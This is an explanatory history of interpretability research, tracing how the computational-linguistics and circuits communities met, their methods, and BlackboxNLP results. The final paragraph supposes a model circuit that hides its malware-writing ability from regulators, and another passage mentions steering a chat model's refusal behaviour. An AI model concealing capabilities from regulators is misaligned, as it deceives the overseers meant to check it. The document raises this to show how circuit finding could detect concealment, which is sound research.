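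Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026). They patched every attention head in prompts that required a particular verb form, such as the third person singular, and correlated the resulting maps of important heads between languages. The maps were much more alike between two languages whose verbs change with the subject than between one such language and one whose verbs don't. English came closer to the languages with changing verbs in the third person singular, the only form in which its regular verbs change. The sharing therefore seems to depend on whether the grammar requires the verb to change in that form, rather than on the language as a whole.

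Heads that were important in two languages also divided their attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt similarly in both. But the prompts were conjugation exercises, with wording such as "Conjugation of the verb" followed by an infinitive, so models may handle agreement differently in ordinary sentences. Gidi and colleagues also compared only where the important heads are and where they attend. No one has yet tested whether a number direction from English would change verbs in Finnish or Turkish, as it does in Spanish.

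## How computational linguistics and the circuits community met

Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested whether Gemma uses the same agreement mechanism in English and Spanish. They took their sentence pairs from linguistics and their method, patching single attention heads, from circuit research. Researchers in these two traditions had worked on similar models for years with little contact. They had different training, published in different places and often wanted different things from the results.

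### A workshop about syntax

Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg and Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop, held in October 2018 at EMNLP, a large natural language processing (NLP) conference. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports that the workshop received 75 submissions and that more than 600 people signed up. The Amsterdam study that used probes to correct an LSTM's verbs won the best paper award.

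Many of the questions came from syntax. Jumelet and Hupkes tested whether an LSTM could recognize that "any" fits in "I did not eat any cookies" but not in "I ate any cookies". It could, though less reliably when "any" was far from the word that permits it. Dhar and Bisazza added a large French corpus to a small Italian one, which improved Italian agreement only modestly. In a survey from the same year, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), Belinkov and Glass noted that much of this research looked for linguistic concepts that earlier language software had used as features.

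These researchers published in peer-reviewed proceedings, and in 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added a track for interpretability. But the researchers had not agreed on how to tell a good analysis method from a bad one. Alishahi and colleagues called this a major challenge and asked for shared tasks, in which teams compete on the same data.

### A programme that began with images

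Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of articles on vision models by OpenAI researchers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and which many researchers had begun to distrust. Several of the OpenAI researchers moved to Anthropic and in 2021 extended this work to transformer language models. They compared their task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

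Many who joined the circuits community came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. A common motive was the belief that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, members shared most results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and their absence from its forums may have looked like a lack of interest.

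### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical and two cultural meanings of the word. The table applies them to four kinds of work.

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | Probe without intervention | Amsterdam's 2018 intervention | Indirect object circuit | Masking words in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: explains causal mechanisms inside a network | No | Yes | Yes | No |
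| Broad technical: describes anything inside a network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the circuits community | No | No | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural: any research on interpreting AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Amsterdam intervention explains only part of the path from input to output, which is enough to meet the narrow technical definition. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires explaining the complete path, but few existing studies would meet it.

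The narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic" depends on who did the work, which leads to odd results. Neel Nanda, a leading circuits researcher, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct". He counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper he credited with the technique. Michael Hanna's study of greater-than is also hard to classify, because he was at Amsterdam but did the work in a Redwood Research programme.

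### How much was rediscovered

Once circuits researchers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were repeating old work. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion wrote in 2023 that one new paper ignored about five years of research on its topic. Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree, writing that the circuits programme was new in computer vision but continued what others were already doing in language.

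**Steering.** Amsterdam's 2018 intervention moved a hidden state $h$ along a probe's weights, by an amount that depended on the probe's error. A typical later steering method adds a fixed vector instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is often the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Both methods push the state along a direction learned from examples, so the basic idea was old. The later method applies the same push to every prompt and doesn't need a correct answer for each sentence. Researchers have also used it on broader behaviour, such as a chat model's refusal to answer. NLP researchers also contributed to the later method. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2022 steering paper by Subramani and colleagues, and trace the approach to the arithmetic with word vectors that became popular in 2013.

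Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues, which appeared at BlackboxNLP. Wang and colleagues later used the technique on the indirect object task. They added a way of following single connections back from the output, and an account of how 26 heads work together that they could test as a whole.

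At the 2018 workshop, Trifonov and colleagues had already presented sentence vectors made sparse so that they were easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back further, to research on sparse coding in the 1990s, which belonged to neither community. The later work was new in its scale, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting sparse features from models with billions of parameters.

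In all three cases, the charge is fair about the basic technique and the missing credit, but weaker about what researchers then did with the technique, especially in the case of patching.

### What the circuits researchers could answer

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), circuits researchers replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour. The best example is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described at Anthropic in 2022. Given "ABABA", a model should continue with "B". An attention head in an early layer records at each position which token came before it. A later head, the induction head, searches for a position that follows an "A" and copies the token found there. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this account went beyond earlier work on single heads, because it explained how two heads work together.

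Complete accounts of how a model gets from input to output are still mostly an aim. An account of induction heads would also have to explain how the model detects the repeating pattern and turns the copied token into a prediction. Wang and colleagues' circuit covers more of the path, but they left all the feed-forward blocks in place when they tested it.

A second answer is that linguists' categories limit what a study can find. A probe for grammatical number can find only grammatical number, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces features first and researchers name them afterwards. This is an advantage when exploring a model. But on the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, 2025), sparse-autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons at locating known variables. That result is little evidence about variables nobody had thought of.

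Circuits researchers could also fairly say that they worked on larger models than the LSTMs of 2018, but this difference did not last. By 2024 the Lausanne group was studying Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. The two communities also borrowed from each other, and the Lausanne group used the logit lens, which an author called nostalgebraist had introduced on LessWrong in 2020.

### Tutorials, grants and a shared benchmark

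In 2023 the organisers of BlackboxNLP invited circuits researchers to a panel on the divide between the two communities. Nanda conceded there that circuits researchers had become more interested in peer-reviewed conferences, but not in specialised NLP venues.

The following year, Hosein Mohebbi, Jaap Jumelet, Michael Hanna, Afra Alishahi and Willem Zuidema gave a tutorial called "Transformer-specific interpretability" at EACL, the ACL's European conference. They taught both context mixing and circuit finding as methods that make use of the transformer's design. All five had worked in Amsterdam or Tilburg, so the tutorial is evidence that European linguistics groups were adopting circuit methods, not that the two communities were teaching together. Joint work came through individuals such as Hanna, who wrote circuit-tracer with researchers at Anthropic. The Barcelona and Groningen primer put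 both traditions' methods into one notation.

Dutch public money supported several of these groups. The InDeep consortium brought together nine principal investigators from five universities, among them Zuidema, Alishahi, Chrupała and Arianna Bisazza. According to InterpretingDL's *InDeep* page, the Dutch research council NWO funded it with 2 million euros from mid-2021 to mid-2026, while the University of Groningen (2020) put the grant at 1.9 million. The partners included the telecoms company KPN, Deloitte and the music service Chordify. The consortium planned to give users useful explanations, build expert knowledge into models and let people correct them. The plan did not mention circuits or catastrophic risk, but a later InDeep programme lists a talk by Zuidema on the mechanistic interpretability of transformers for time series. His institute's page, ILLC's *Our research*, also describes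 how the group adapted the logit lens and causal interventions to speech models.

BlackboxNLP changed too. The eighth workshop, held in Suzhou in November 2025, drew 99 submissions. Its proceedings, *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025), list mechanistic interpretability as the first topic and context mixing as the second. The organisers chose only three papers for talks, including the circuit-tracer paper.

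That year's workshop also included a shared task on circuits, seven years after the first organisers had asked for shared tasks. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe two tracks, both using the MIB benchmark. In the first, teams submitted circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of a model. The performance score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so it rewards circuits that favour the right answer even more strongly than the full model does. The distance score measures how far the curve is from 1, a perfect match with the model. These are results for the indirect object task:

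| Method | GPT-2 small: performance | GPT-2 small: distance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: performance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's averaged gradients, as a baseline | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Average of four methods (Mondorf and colleagues) | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Only connections with a stable effect (Nikankin and colleagues) | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Whole paths instead of connections (Brunello and colleagues) | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

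Higher performance and lower distance are better. The Munich team, which averaged several methods, improved performance considerably but hardly changed the distance. Omitting components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers, can raise a circuit's performance score, so the higher score does not necessarily mean a better explanation. The Amsterdam baseline was already close to the full model on this task.

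Participants in the second track had to map hidden states to a known variable, such as the country a city is in. The baseline was a trained linear map. A team from Munich added a non-linear function during training, and for Llama-3.1 8B the share of successful interventions on the country rose from 58% to 70%. For the carried digit in addition problems, it fell from 54% to 53%. Arad and colleagues cite the Zurich and Lausanne theorem to warn that a non-linear map may find variables the model doesn't contain. A simpler version did about as well as the most flexible one, which eases this concern but does not replace a control.

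Only four teams entered, and two of them had mostly the same members. The organisers came from both traditions' usual institutions, including Tilburg, Groningen and the Technion. Their funding also came from both traditions' usual sources. In their paper, they thank NWO's InDeep project, the European Research Council and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

The ninth workshop, scheduled for 28 October 2026 in Budapest, has a new track for repeating published results. One reason, according to BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026), is that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Zhang and Bowman had reported the same problem for probes at the first workshop. The seven-item reading list for the accompanying reproducibility challenge (BlackboxNLP, 2026) includes two LessWrong posts alongside conference papers.

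Barez and colleagues write that the once scattered communities have increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability". Their author list supports this, since it includes Naomi Saphra and researchers from Edinburgh alongside members of AI safety organisations. The convergence also had practical causes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the circuits label attracted students and grants, which gave NLP researchers a reason to adopt it whatever their methods.

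### The argument for philosophers

A group at the University of Copenhagen wants to bring philosophy into the field as well. The group includes philosophers and the computer scientists Constanza Fierro and Anders Søgaard. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often treat conceptual problems as purely empirical ones.

For example, the word "feature" can refer to a direction inside a model or to the property that the direction represents. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. This distinction separates the research question of what a model represents from the question of where the model represents it.

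Sparse autoencoders are another example, since they split a model into more or fewer features depending on the researchers' settings. Many see this as a failure to find the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct division, just as biologists can study an organ or its cells. This reply works for descriptions at different levels, but it doesn't settle a case like the two XOR algorithms from Grenoble, which describe the same neurons and lead to opposite predictions about a patch.

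The paper also describes how philosophers have influenced experiments. Several teams had trained probes to tell from a model's hidden states whether a statement was true, and one team called this extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes generalised badly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and added interventions. The requirement that a model use the information was already familiar from probing, though, and the Amsterdam group had tested it in 2018. Herrmann, now in Groningen, has since spoken about standards for such beliefs at an InDeep meeting.

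Research on introspection is a stronger case. A model that describes itself accurately may only be drawing on general knowledge about language models. The philosopher Robert Long proposed tests to rule this out and later worked on one with interpretability researchers. They checked whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model does after training on the first model's outputs.

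In the last example, which is about deception, Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. The first hides from regulators that a model can write malware, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third refuses to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. Circuit finding might identify all three as concealment, but developers would still have to decide which to remove.
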